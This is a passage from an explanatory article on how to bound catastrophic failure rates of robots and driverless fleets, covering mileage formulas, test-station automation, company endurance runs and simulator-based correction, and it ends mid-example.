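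The first row is the rule of three, 3.0 divided by the human rate. It assumes no failures, but by 2015 Google's test fleet had been in 11 crashes, two of them with injuries, over about 1.3 million miles. Counting each injury crash as one injury, the bound for two failures is 6.3 per 1.3 million miles, or about 480 per 100 million. This is six times the human rate, so the test miles could not rule out that the cars were much worse than people. Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is true for deaths, but not for injuries and crashes if the cars are much better than people.

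The last row comes from a formula for a fleet with failure rate λ and a human rate H:

miles = λ · [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

The RAND formula relies on the normal curve, which works well for the 20% improvement because a fleet that drives 11 billion miles would have about 99 deaths. The formula is unreliable when there are few deaths. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that even a fleet with no deaths would need. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the RAND calculation and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo for this problem, and proposes a criterion designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

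Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the mileages are too low in other respects. They treat the human rate as known, but drivers don't report every crash, and one estimate puts the true rate at 382 crashes per 100 million miles instead of the reported 190. The human rate also changes. Deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became safer, so a test lasting decades would end with an outdated benchmark.

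### What driverless fleets have made measurable

Members of a safety engineers' mailing list discussed in December 2025 whether the 2016 paper still holds. Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, called it dated because others have since explored the limits of such a calculation. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the questions nor the calculations had aged, and complained that Kalra and Paddock had not mentioned Butler and Finelli. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but the number of miles has changed.

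Driverless fleets can now drive enough miles to test whether their injury and crash rates are lower than those of human drivers, which looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. At 2013 rates, human driving over that distance would result in about 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and one death. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 100 million miles is enough to detect an injury rate about 25% below the human rate, or a crash rate about 17% below. About 16 million miles would be enough to detect an injury rate half the human one.

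That mileage was still too low to show that a fleet's death rate is below that of human drivers. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 34% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death would put an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles on a fleet's rate, nearly three times the human figure. A fleet with three times the mileage could show a rate below the human figure, but only if nobody had died, even in crashes that another driver caused, because the human figure includes those deaths too.

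Mileage alone is not enough for a fair comparison, because the taxis drive in selected cities, while the national figures include motorways, country roads and motorcycles. The operator also updates the software, so the 100 million miles belong to many versions of the driving system. If an update introduced a fault last month, it would barely show in a failure rate averaged over all those miles.

A manufacturer of kitchen robots could collect trials in the same way. A thousand robots that each rack twelve cups a day would complete three million trials in about eight months, enough to bound the catastrophic failure rate at one in a million if none ended in a catastrophic failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, about 30 owners would have had an accident by then.

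## Why does a high success rate say little about catastrophic failures?

A high success rate is weak evidence that a policy is safe, for four separate reasons, although inferring safety from it is sometimes reasonable. The inference is tempting because nearly all laboratories have a success rate, while few can run thousands of harmless trials, and because a policy that racks the cup 95% of the time seems likely to be fairly careful.

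### Failures of unequal cost

Suppose policies A and B both rack the cup in 95% of trials. A's failures are all harmless. Most of B's are too, but once in 500 trials B drives the gripper into the counter and wrecks the gripper. A test of 50 trials has a 90% chance, (499/500)^50, of including no such collision, so the two policies will usually look equally good.

The success rate gives every failure the same weight. The expected cost weights each kind of failure by its price:

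expected cost per trial = Σⱼ (probability of failure kind j) · (cost of kind j)

Suppose an ordinary failure costs $1, for the minute someone spends putting the cup back, and a collision costs $2,000, for a new gripper and the lost working days. Over 1,000 trials, policy A costs $50. Policy B has on average 48 ordinary failures and two collisions, which cost $4,048. If more training raised B's success rate to 99% without reducing collisions, B would still cost $4,008. A policy that succeeded only 80% of the time but never hit anything would cost $200. The exact prices don't matter much, because collisions make up most of B's cost as long as one collision costs more than 24 ordinary failures.

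Recording the cost of each trial doesn't solve the problem either. B's true average is about $4 per trial. A 50-trial test estimates it at about 5 cents if there are no collisions and about $40 if there is one, so no test of this size comes close to the true average. Estimating the collision rate with a standard error of 20% takes about 25 collisions, or 12,500 trials. And if the damage is an injury, many people would refuse to put a price on it. They would want a limit on how often it happens, which the success rate doesn't provide.

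Policies with equal success rates do differ in how often they hit things, at least in simulation. *Where Robotic Manipulation Meets Structured and Scalable Evaluation* (2025) introduced RoboEval, a benchmark of eight simulated two-armed tasks that records measures of safety and stability as well as success. Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rho*, used it to compare their own model with three others:

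| Model | Success rate | Self-collisions per run | Collisions with surroundings per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 61% | 0.017 | 1.03 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61% | 0.095 | 1.25 |
| π0.5 | 67% | 0.038 | 0.99 |
| Rho | 73% | 0.035 | 1.02 |

MolmoAct2 and GR00T N1.7 succeed equally often, but GR00T N1.7 has more than five times as many self-collisions. These are averages over three evaluations of 800 runs each, so the difference is probably real. However, the table counts contacts without measuring their force, and many may have been harmless. NVIDIA, which developed the RoboLab simulation benchmark, similarly notes that a policy gets the same credit for reaching the goal with jerky, meandering motion as for reaching it smoothly.

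### Conditions missing from the test

An overall failure rate is a weighted sum over conditions. If wᵢ is the share of trials that take place in condition i, and qᵢ is the catastrophic failure rate in that condition, then

q = Σᵢ wᵢ · qᵢ

A condition that never occurs in the test has a weight of zero there, so the trials provide no direct evidence about its failure rate. Suppose a child's hand is on the counter in 1% of the cup robot's trials in a real kitchen, but the laboratory only tests with nobody nearby. After 2,995 harmless trials, the upper bound for the tested condition is 0.1%. The rate with a hand on the counter could still be anything up to 100%, so the bound for the kitchen is

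0.99 · 0.1% + 0.01 · 100% ≈ 1.1%

Another million harmless trials with nobody nearby would only bring this down to about 1%.

Ordinary success rates also change with the conditions. The spill-cleaning policy that Snyder and colleagues tested succeeded in 80% of trials with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones. In the Rho team's plug-insertion test, extra training on the same type of robot raised the score from 18 to 26 out of 30, and much of the improvement came from plug positions near the edge of the range in the demonstrations. A tester who kept the plug near the middle might have seen little improvement. Conditions also change after testing. Understanding AI (2026) describes a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that needed training for every new product, so a success rate measured on last month's stock would not apply to products added this month.

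In September 2026 Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published results from testing its robots on tidying up toys, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Market Business News, the robots had learned the three tasks elsewhere, and Figure did not train or adjust them in the test homes. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the model, Helix 2.5, completed 237 of 420 blind trials, or 56%. A version with the same task training, but without prior training on the company's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (2026) notes that these are the company's own figures, without independent peer review.

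Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that the robot passed the tidying task only if it put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket. A robot that handled each of 14 toys correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 56% of trials.

For hazards that depend on the home, the number of homes matters more than the number of trials. The 420 trials average 14 per home, and all the trials in one home share the same floor and stairs. If one home in 50 has a dangerous feature, a random sample of 30 homes has a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of including none with that feature. Even a feature found in one home in 11 has about a 6% chance of being missed. Gulf News lists children, pets, stairs, fragile items and hot appliances among the things a household robot would have to work around safely. A test can include homes with all of these without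 including a trial in which a child runs in front of the robot.

The result also doesn't show how much a policy's success rate drops in an unfamiliar home. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in unfamiliar homes as its predecessor, Helix 02, did at a single site where Figure had collected training data. Because the models differ, this comparison combines the effect of an unfamiliar home with the effect of a better model.

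### When the tester steps in

In Figure's test, a run counted as a failure whenever a person intervened for safety reasons. This rule is a strict measure of success but is less informative about harm. A run in which someone catches the robot before it falls onto a glass table would count the same among the 183 failures as a run in which one corner of a towel is two inches out of place. Because the person prevented the damage, nobody can count the damage that would have occurred otherwise.

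Let q be the catastrophic failure rate of the policy without supervision, and c the share of catastrophes that the tester prevents. The test then has a catastrophic failure rate of

q · (1 − c)

If a policy left alone would cause a catastrophe in 2% of trials (q) and the tester prevents 95% of those catastrophes (c), the rate in the test is 0.1%. A test of 299 trials would then have a 74% chance of showing no catastrophe. In that case, the evaluator would report an upper bound of 1%, which is half the policy's rate when left alone. Dividing the bound by 1 − c corrects it, but gives an upper bound of 20%, which is hardly useful. The correction also requires knowing c, and measuring c would mean letting some catastrophes happen.

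An evaluator who records interventions separately can calculate an upper bound on the catastrophic failure rate under two extreme assumptions. In Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking benchmark, the tester stopped ACT for safety in 3 of 151 runs and SmolVLA in 22 of 118. Assuming no run did any damage, the upper bounds are 2.0% for ACT and 2.5% for SmolVLA if every stop was unnecessary, and about 5% and 26% if every stop prevented a catastrophe. SmolVLA's bound therefore depends mostly on what would have happened in the 22 runs the tester stopped. A second person could watch the videos and judge which stops were necessary, which would narrow the range but add another source of error.

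The failure rate measured with a tester present applies to a robot that someone will always supervise to the same standard. Market Business News reports that owners of 1X's NEO household robot will be able to schedule remote expert supervision for unfamiliar or more complicated tasks. A buyer would need to know the unsupervised failure rate for the rest of the robot's work.

### Kinds of failure that haven't occurred yet

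Even a perfectly supervised record only contains the kinds of failure that have already happened. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the record to estimate how likely the next trial is to produce a kind of outcome that has not occurred before:

probability of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

N₁ is the number of kinds of outcome seen exactly once in n trials. If a given trial had come last, its outcome would have been new only if no other trial had the same kind of outcome. This is true of exactly N₁ of the n trials.

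The same result follows from the probabilities. If kind j has probability pⱼ, the chance that it appears exactly once in n trials is n · pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives the expected value of the estimate:

Σⱼ pⱼ · (1 − pⱼ)^(n−1)

Each term is the probability that kind j is absent from the first n − 1 trials and occurs in trial n. So on average, the estimate equals the chance that trial n shows a new kind, which is almost the same as the chance that trial n + 1 does.

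Suppose 200 trials of the cup policy end like this:

| Outcome | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Cup racked | 180 |
| Gripper closes beside the cup | 9 |
| Cup dropped on the way | 5 |
| Time runs out | 3 |
| Rack pushed into the sink | 1 |
| Arm's cable caught on the tap | 1 |
| Sponge racked instead of the cup | 1 |

Three kinds of failure occurred exactly once in the 200 trials, so the next trial has about a 1.5% chance (3/200) of failing in a new way. If one in 30 of these new failures were catastrophic, they alone would cause a catastrophe in one trial out of 2,000. If another 200 trials repeated all three rare failures and added only one new kind, seen once, the number of kinds seen exactly once (N₁) would fall to 1 and the estimate would fall to 0.25% (1/400).

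The estimate is rough with so few trials: its standard error in the first 200 is about 0.9 percentage points, more than half the estimate. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is as misleading as the zero-width Wald interval after a perfect score.

The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If the nine missed grasps had nine different causes and the evaluator listed them separately, N₁ would be 12 and the estimate would be 6%. The evaluator should therefore settle the categories before the test. The formula also assumes that the next trial comes from the same distribution as the test, so the estimate doesn't cover new kinds of failure that would arise in a different kitchen.

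### When fewer failures mean fewer accidents

There is a reasonable reply to all this. Ordinary and catastrophic failures often have the same causes, so a policy with fewer of one should have fewer of the other. If we leave aside the trials that succeed and still do harm, the catastrophic failure rate is

q = (1 − p) · h

where p is the success rate and h is the share of failures that are catastrophic. The reply is right if h stays the same when p improves.

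Raising the success rate sometimes reduces catastrophic failures too. Suppose a cup-handling policy misjudges the cup's position in 10% of trials, and one in 50 of those misjudgments makes the gripper hit and break a wine glass, so the policy breaks a glass in 0.2% of trials. If more demonstrations halve the number of misjudgments, they also halve the number of broken glasses, assuming the arm moves the same way after a misjudgment as it did before the extra training. This is a fair assumption for two versions of one policy that run on the same robot, in the same scenes, with the same speed and force.

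Whether a higher success rate means fewer catastrophic failures depends on which failures have become rarer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) separates erratic failures, in which the policy's successive plans are inconsistent, from failures to make progress on the task. A policy that behaves erratically less often will probably also hit fewer things, but one that only gets stuck less often may be just as likely to hit something as before.

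A faster policy can succeed more often and do more damage. Suppose the old policy runs out of time in 6% of trials and fails for other reasons in 4%. A new policy moves the robot 1.5 times as fast and never runs out of time, so the success rate rises from 90% to 96%. Both policies strike a glass in 0.2% of trials, but the new policy's impacts have 2.25 times the energy, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. If one strike in ten breaks the glass at the old speed and one in two at the new speed, breakages rise from 1 in 5,000 trials to 1 in 1,000. The faster robot also does more trials per hour, so breakages per hour rise more than fivefold.

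Extra force has a similar effect. One of the Rho team's physical tasks is to flip switches stiff enough that one arm has to hold the box in place while the other pushes. A policy that pushed harder might flip more switches, but it would also do more damage whenever it missed one.

A more successful policy may also get into dangerous situations more often. Suppose the old policy picks up a cup of hot tea in half its trials and spills it on someone in 1% of those, or 0.5% of all trials. The new policy picks up the cup in 95% of its trials and spills it on someone in 0.8% of those, or 0.76% of all trials. The new policy is less likely to spill a cup it is carrying, but it hurts people more often because it carries the cup in more trials. This may be part of why, in the pancake tests of Kress-Gazit's group, the more successful policy had two collisions and the less successful one had none.

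Developers can also raise h unintentionally by fixing the failures they see. If policy B's developers train away most of its ordinary failures but never see the collision that happens once in 500 trials, its success rate could rise from 95% to 99% with no change in the collision rate. Collisions would then make up 20% of its failures instead of 4%.

The RoboEval comparison includes only four models, too few to establish whether self-collisions rise or fall with success rate. Rho had the highest success rate, and MolmoAct2 and GR00T N1.7 tied for the lowest. Rho had about twice as many self-collisions as MolmoAct2 but far fewer than GR00T N1.7.

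*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park et al., 2026), a survey of research on robot safety in long tasks, accepts reliability as evidence of safety only when it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard. For the cup robot, this could mean showing that the arm strikes glasses because it misjudges positions, and that the new training reduced those misjudgments without changing the arm's speed or force. Directly measuring h, the share of failures that are catastrophic, would take far more trials. Policy B has a catastrophe in 4% of its failures, so 2,000 trials would contain about 100 failures and four catastrophes. Those counts would still be compatible with a true share of 2% or 8%.

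## Can automated test stations and long runs supply enough trials?

A robot that resets its own scene can collect trials overnight without a tester, and some companies now run robots on one job for days or months. Both approaches can yield thousands of trials, enough to bound a catastrophic failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, but not at 1 in a million. Automation can also leave the trials that matter most for safety out of the count.

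### A station that resets itself

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, describe a robot station that replaces the tester with learned components. One of its tasks is to put a plastic eggplant in a toy sink, and a trial goes like this:

1. The policy under test controls the arm for up to 100 steps.
2. A success classifier decides from the camera image whether the eggplant is in the sink. It is a vision-language model that the team retrained on about 1,000 labelled images, which took less than ten minutes to collect.
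3. A second learned policy, the reset policy, puts the eggplant back in its starting area. It learned this from 50 to 100 demonstrations, some of which start from failed attempts.
4. Another classifier checks the reset, and the reset policy tries again if necessary. After about three failed resets in a row, or a motor fault that a restart doesn't clear, the station messages a person on call.

The team uses a classifier or a reset policy only once it is right more than 95% of the time. Preparing a new task takes about three hours of human work, plus training time.

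On two drawer tasks, one station ran about 850 trials in 24 hours with three interventions. Those trials had at most 70 steps. With 100 steps the total would be nearer 600, and the paper's introduction gives 500 a day. The station is slightly slower than a person, but it needed only about three minutes of human time for work that would have taken a tester about 16 hours. If none of the 850 trials contained a catastrophic failure, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would be 0.35%. At the same pace, one station would need three and a half days to reach a bound of 0.1%, five weeks for 0.01%, and almost ten years for 1 in a million.

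### Agreement with human testers

To check the station, Zhou's team tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each policy on each task, and compared the results with evaluations run by people. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, and the policies ranked in nearly the same order.

The station tended to score the policies slightly higher than the human-run tests did. It recorded 408 successes in 1,500 trials, while the human-run tests recorded 379. Its count was higher in ten of the 30 comparisons and lower in only two. Failed resets are one likely cause. In a separate analysis of 50 eggplant trials, the team found three false successes that followed failed resets. Presumably the eggplant was still in the sink when the next trial began, so the classifier recorded a success that the policy hadn't achieved. A person can find such trials by going through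 the station's report, which takes one or two minutes for 50 trials.

The two methods also agree more closely than separate trials should. Both recorded at least one success in 17 of the 30 comparisons, and in eight of those the counts are identical, for example 38 and 38, or 47 and 47. Independent trials would match in only two or three. This could be because people rescored some of the station's own runs, in which case the comparison tests the scoring more than the resets.

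### The trials that AutoEval repeats

When the arm hits something hard enough to cause a motor fault, AutoEval restarts the motor, repeats the trial and excludes the first attempt from the success rate. Zhou and colleagues found many such faults in the 50-trial analysis. If a policy causes a motor fault in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of the others, its reported success rate is 80%, although it succeeded in only 64% of all attempts. The omission is worse for a safety estimate, because the evaluator needs to count hard collisions. The station's report lists the motor restarts, so an evaluator can add the excluded attempts back.

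The station also limits how far the arm can reach and how hard each joint can push. The team taped the drawer and the cloth to the table and covered the sink with plastic wrap so that the gripper wouldn't jam. These precautions make sense for a robot that runs unattended, but a bound calculated from its harmless trials applies only to an arm with the same restraints.

Long operation can also change the robot. The team tested one policy on the drawer nine times in a row, which took about 11 hours. The success rate was stable for eight hours and then fell, which the team attributes to overheated motors. The station now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. Over two months and about 200 hours of operation, repeated tests of two policies on three tasks gave success rates within six percentage points of the original results.

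These results come from fixed scenes under constant lighting. AutoEval does not yet vary the lighting, camera angle or surrounding objects in a controlled way, so all its trials may amount to a single session.

### Continuous play without resets

AutoEval needs a new reset policy and a new classifier for each scene. Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, avoid both by letting the robot carry on from wherever the last task left the objects:

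1. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes a task, such as putting a marker in a cup. It estimates the difficulty and writes two to four yes/no questions about progress.
2. The software checks that the objects are visible and the task is safe.
3. The policy under test has 30 to 120 seconds to attempt the task, depending on its difficulty.
4. Another model answers the questions from video frames. The answers add up to a progress score between 0 and 100%.
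5. The first model proposes a new task for the scene as it now is.

Acrylic barriers keep the objects within the robot's reach. A station completes 23.0 trials an hour, including the time spent proposing and checking tasks, compared with 14.8 with a human tester. It needs about five minutes of human work per 100 trials instead of four hours.

Different policies get different tasks, so the team pairs similar trials before comparing them. The pairing takes account of the difficulty, the objects and the kind of movement. If policies A and B have progress scores P(A) and P(B), policy A gets this share of a win:

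P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

If A scores 60% and B scores 20%, A gets three quarters of a win. It gets the same share if the scores are 30% and 10%. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking, then gives each policy a strength θ. The fitted strengths bring A's expected share against B, 1/(1 + e^(θ(B) − θ(A))), as close as possible to the observed shares across all pairs.

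Sandhu's team, at NVIDIA, compared five policies in this way and also tested them conventionally on 20 tasks, with resets and human scoring. The conventional test had 198 trials in all, about 40 per policy. The table shows 350 continuous-play trials per policy:

| Policy | Progress, continuous play | Progress, conventional test | Full success, continuous play | Full success, conventional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
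| DreamZero | 38.5% | 54.4% | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | 30.7% | 45.0% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 23.2% | 43.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 17.3% | 27.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The two methods rank the policies by progress in the same order except that the last two are swapped, which gives a rank correlation of 0.90. Unrelated methods would agree this well about 4% of the time. The true agreement may be weaker, because the paper's task-by-task results for the conventional test average 41% for π0.5, not 45%. The lower figure would put π0.5 behind GR00T N1.7 and reduce the rank correlation to 0.80.

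A single ranking can also hide differences between kinds of task. Sandhu and colleagues used the continuous-play results to predict that π0.5 would beat GR00T N1.7 at placing objects and lose to it at rotating them. They fixed their predicted rankings of three policies on ten new tasks before the 240 further trials, which confirmed the full order on nine tasks.

### What continuous play gives up

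The two methods in the table differ far more in their success rates than in how they rank the policies. Continuous-play scores depend on which tasks the model proposes, so, like RoboArena's scores, they are useful for ranking policies but not for estimating a failure rate.

The automatic scoring is lenient too. On 1,454 questions, it agreed with people 90.7% of the time, but a third of its "yes" answers were wrong. By calculation, the policies achieved about 18% of the milestones but received credit for about 25%. Correcting for this lowered every policy's score without changing the ranking. The questions also measure progress rather than harm, and the instructions for proposing tasks rule out several ways a household robot could hurt someone, such as pouring, cutting, throwing and lifting heavy objects.

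Dropping the resets makes successive trials dependent, because each trial starts from the state the policy left behind. If a policy knocks the cup into a corner, it may hardly be able to reach the cup in its next few tasks. Its failures then come in clusters, which reduces the effective sample size. Damage can also make a repeat failure impossible. A policy that breaks the drawer on task 40 can't break it again on task 41, so the count of broken drawers stays at one however likely the policy is to break drawers.

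Sandhu's team reduced the dependence by matching tasks and by alternating the policies in 530 of the trials, but acknowledges that some remains. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends analysing whole runs for this reason, but warns that even statistical methods designed for clustered data can be unreliable with only a few runs. Sandhu's team recommends using continuous play to screen policies before a controlled test, which seems the right use for it.

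### Mean time between interventions

A factory manager needs to know how much work a robot gets through and how often someone has to help it. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, reports both for continuous runs. If a run lasts T seconds and contains N completed tasks and K interventions, then

tasks per hour = N / (T/3600)

mean time between interventions = T / K

In the physical test, a humanoid robot spent an hour repeatedly taking an object from each of two bins and dropping them into a box passing on a conveyor belt. An intervention was either a timeout, when the robot hadn't finished within the time allowed, or an abort, when the operator stopped it. The operator reset the robot after each intervention. After five in a row, someone also shuffled the objects in the bins.

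The company compared its policy with two others. In the table, "repeated-task data" means that training included unstructured play and demonstrations in which a person did the task many times without a reset:

| Policy | Tasks per hour | Mean time between interventions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, standard data | 19 | 46.1 s | 19.6% |
| GR00T N1.5, standard data | 33 | 53.7 s | 33.0% |
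| GR00T N1.5, repeated-task data | 63 | 78.2 s | 57.7% |
| π0.5, repeated-task data | 79 | 94.6 s | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137.4 s | 82.7% |

The repeated-task data helped both of the other policies, which suggests that drift from one task to the next was a large part of the problem.

An average of 137.4 seconds between interventions means about 26 interventions in the hour. Habilis-β completed 124 tasks, and 124 out of 150 is 82.7%, so the interventions are the failed attempts. Timeouts and safety stops count equally, as they did in Figure's home tests, so the average is a poor measure of harm.

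The time limit also sets a floor on the mean time between interventions, because a robot that never moved would still average about one time limit between them. In the simulated tests, the limits averaged 20 seconds, and GR00T N1.5 with standard data had a mean time between interventions of 20.4 seconds with a success rate of 0.5%.

Speed also affects the time between interventions. In simulation, a version of Habilis-β without accelerated movements completed 250.5 tasks an hour, with 72.4 seconds between interventions. The faster version completed 572.6 tasks an hour, with 39.2 seconds between interventions. It needed help more often per hour because it attempted more tasks, even though its success rate was slightly higher.

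One hour is too short to measure even this frequent an intervention rate precisely. Habilis-β needed 26 interventions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 3.5 minutes for the mean time between them. The better version of π0.5 needed 38. If the two policies needed help equally often, a difference at least this large would occur about 17% of the time. The evidence that Habilis-β fails less often per attempt is much stronger, because it made more attempts in the same hour. If nobody got hurt and nothing broke in that hour, the 95% upper bound on the rate of catastrophic failures is three per hour.

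### What company endurance runs support

Several companies have published much longer runs. The figures below are self-reported, and the last column gives the upper bound on the rate of serious accidents if none occurred:

| Run | Amount of work | Reported failures | Bound if no serious accident occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1, folding napkins | 24 hours, more than 700 or 850 napkins | 0.6% of napkins, no interventions | 1 in 8 hours |
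| Figure 03, sorting packages | 200 hours, about 249,560 packages | no hardware failures | 1 in 67 hours |
| Figure 02, loading car parts | more than 1,250 hours, 90,000 parts | no count, but some hardware failures | 1 in 417 hours |

DYNA-1, a policy from the start-up Dyna Robotics, controls a pair of arms. The company's press release, carried by RoboticsTomorrow (2025), claims a 99.4% success rate without human intervention. Sources differ on how many napkins the robot folded. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes an internal test with more than 700, while a post announcing the model, reproduced by SuperX, and *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) both say more than 850. A 0.6% failure rate means about four failures in 700 napkins or five in 850, and in both cases the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.3%. A failure was presumably a napkin that didn't meet what Robotics and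 Automation News (2025) calls restaurant standards.

Figure's package-sorting run of May 2026 began as an eight-hour livestream. TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo* quotes chief executive Brett Adcock as saying the company kept going after "zero failures". Noqta's *Figure AI's F.03 Humanoids Cross 200 Hours of Nonstop Package Sorting* (2026) gives the company's total of about 249,560 packages. If each package were an independent trial, the bound would be one failure per 83,000 packages. At about 1,250 packages an hour, that is the same result as one failure per 67 hours, although it sounds much better.

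The claim of "zero failures" seems to refer to hardware breakdowns rather than sorting errors. The website Live in the Future specifies zero hardware failures, and OODA Loop reports that the company planned to continue until a robot physically broke down, so a misplaced package would not have ended the run. The bound therefore applies to the rate of breakdowns, not to how often the robots dropped or missorted packages.

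The BMW deployment is the longest of the three. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that its robot worked ten-hour shifts loading sheet-metal parts for welding. The company's targets were more than 99% correct loading cycles per shift and no interventions, but it doesn't report whether the robot met them. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts take about 30,000 cycles, so a robot that barely met the first target could have misloaded about 300 times.

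The statement reports "minimal hardware failures", most often in the forearm, but gives no count of serious accidents. Even if there were none in the 1,250 hours, the true rate could still be one every 417 hours, or about one every eight weeks at 50 hours a week.

### When the hours can be added together

A software update may change the failure rate, so hours from before and after it can't simply be added together. Suppose a robot works T₁ hours with an old version of its policy and T₂ hours with a new one, without a serious accident. If the rates per hour are λ₁ and λ₂, the data only limit their weighted sum:

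λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ ≤ 3.0

The old version may account for none of that sum, so the bound on the new version is 3.0/T₂. If Figure had updated its policy after 1,000 of the 1,250 hours at BMW, the bound for the new version would be based on the remaining 250 hours, or 1 failure in 83 hours. Figure could count the earlier hours only if it had good evidence that the update hadn't made the robot more dangerous. The same applies to hardware changes. Figure has retired the robot that worked at BMW and redesigned the wrist electronics for its successor, and the redesign may remove the known faults and introduce others.

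Several robots with the same policy also share its flaws. Suppose a policy behaves dangerously with a type of shiny package that arrives on one day in 100. Ten robots running in one warehouse for 30 days work as many hours as one robot running for 300 days, but they have a 74% chance of never encountering the shiny packages, compared with 5% for the single robot. Using many robots helps find defects in individual machines, but three are too few. If one robot in 20 has a faulty cable, there is an 86% chance that none of the three has it.

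Interventions can go unreported or fall outside the definition. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) notes that many viewers of Figure's livestream suspected people were secretly controlling the robots, though the company denies any remote control. Handovers between robots are a more ordinary difficulty. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the robots handed over to each other. A faulty robot could therefore be replaced while the work continued, and a run without downtime could still include robots that needed attention. If a company records only half of all serious events, 1,250 hours with no recorded events supports a bound of 1 in 208 hours instead of 1 in 417.

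Extending a run because nothing has gone wrong, as Figure did, does not invalidate the bound. If the true rate is above 3.0/T, the chance of reaching T hours without a failure is below 5%, whatever the original plan was. But companies also choose which runs to publish, and the bound becomes too optimistic when a company makes several runs and publishes only the best. For the longest of ten runs, the 3.0 in the formula must be 5.3, so 200 hours without a failure would support a bound of only one failure per 38 hours. A livestream announced beforehand largely avoids this problem, because the audience would see any failure too.

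## Can simulation replace some of the physical trials?

A simulator can supply the many trials that rare failures require, since it can run the cup policy a million times without wearing out a gripper or breaking a glass. But a simulated success rate can be badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues compared their automated station with SIMPLER, a simulator with realistic-looking copies of real test scenes. A policy called Open π0 put the eggplant in the sink in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 trials on the real arm.

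But simulation overestimated the same policy's success at moving the eggplant to a basket, with 45 successes out of 50 in simulation and 7 out of 50 on the real arm. Averaged over the two tasks, the policy's success rate was 51% in simulation and 54% in reality, so the average alone would have made the simulation look very accurate. Across all six policies and the four simulated tasks, the simulated and real success rates differ by 22.5 percentage points on average. For opening a drawer, the average difference is only about 9 points. Because the errors depend this much on the policy and the task, no single correction factor would fix them.

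Zhou's team lists several causes. Contact, collisions and friction are hard to simulate, and nobody can measure every friction coefficient or motor delay in the real scene precisely enough to copy it. Real cameras also deliver noisy, delayed images whose textures and lighting differ slightly from the simulated ones, and some policies tolerate these differences better than others. The team left its fifth task, folding a cloth, out of the comparison because the simulator could not handle soft objects.

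### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, accept that the simulator is wrong and measure by how much. Their method, SureSim, uses prediction-powered inference, a technique for combining a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions:

1. The evaluator draws many scenes from the test distribution and runs the policy in a simulated copy of each.
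2. The evaluator picks n of these scenes at random and runs the real robot in them too. These are the paired trials.
3. The evaluator averages the difference between the real and simulated results over the pairs, and adds it to the simulated average.

Write Yᵢ for the real result in scene i and fᵢ for the simulated one. If N further scenes have only a simulated result, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

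The first sum covers the N simulated-only scenes and the second covers the n pairs. If the simulator is 8 points too pessimistic on average, the first term is 8 points too low and the second adds 8 points back. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, but a bad simulator makes it less precise. Its variance is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

The physical trials alone would give a variance of Var(Y)/n. Simulated runs are easy to produce, so the evaluator can make N large enough to make the second term negligible. The simulator then helps if Var(Y − f) is smaller than Var(Y), that is, if the paired differences vary less than the real results.

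Suppose the cup policy has 100 paired trials with these results:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 60 | 2 |
| Simulated failure | 10 | 28 |

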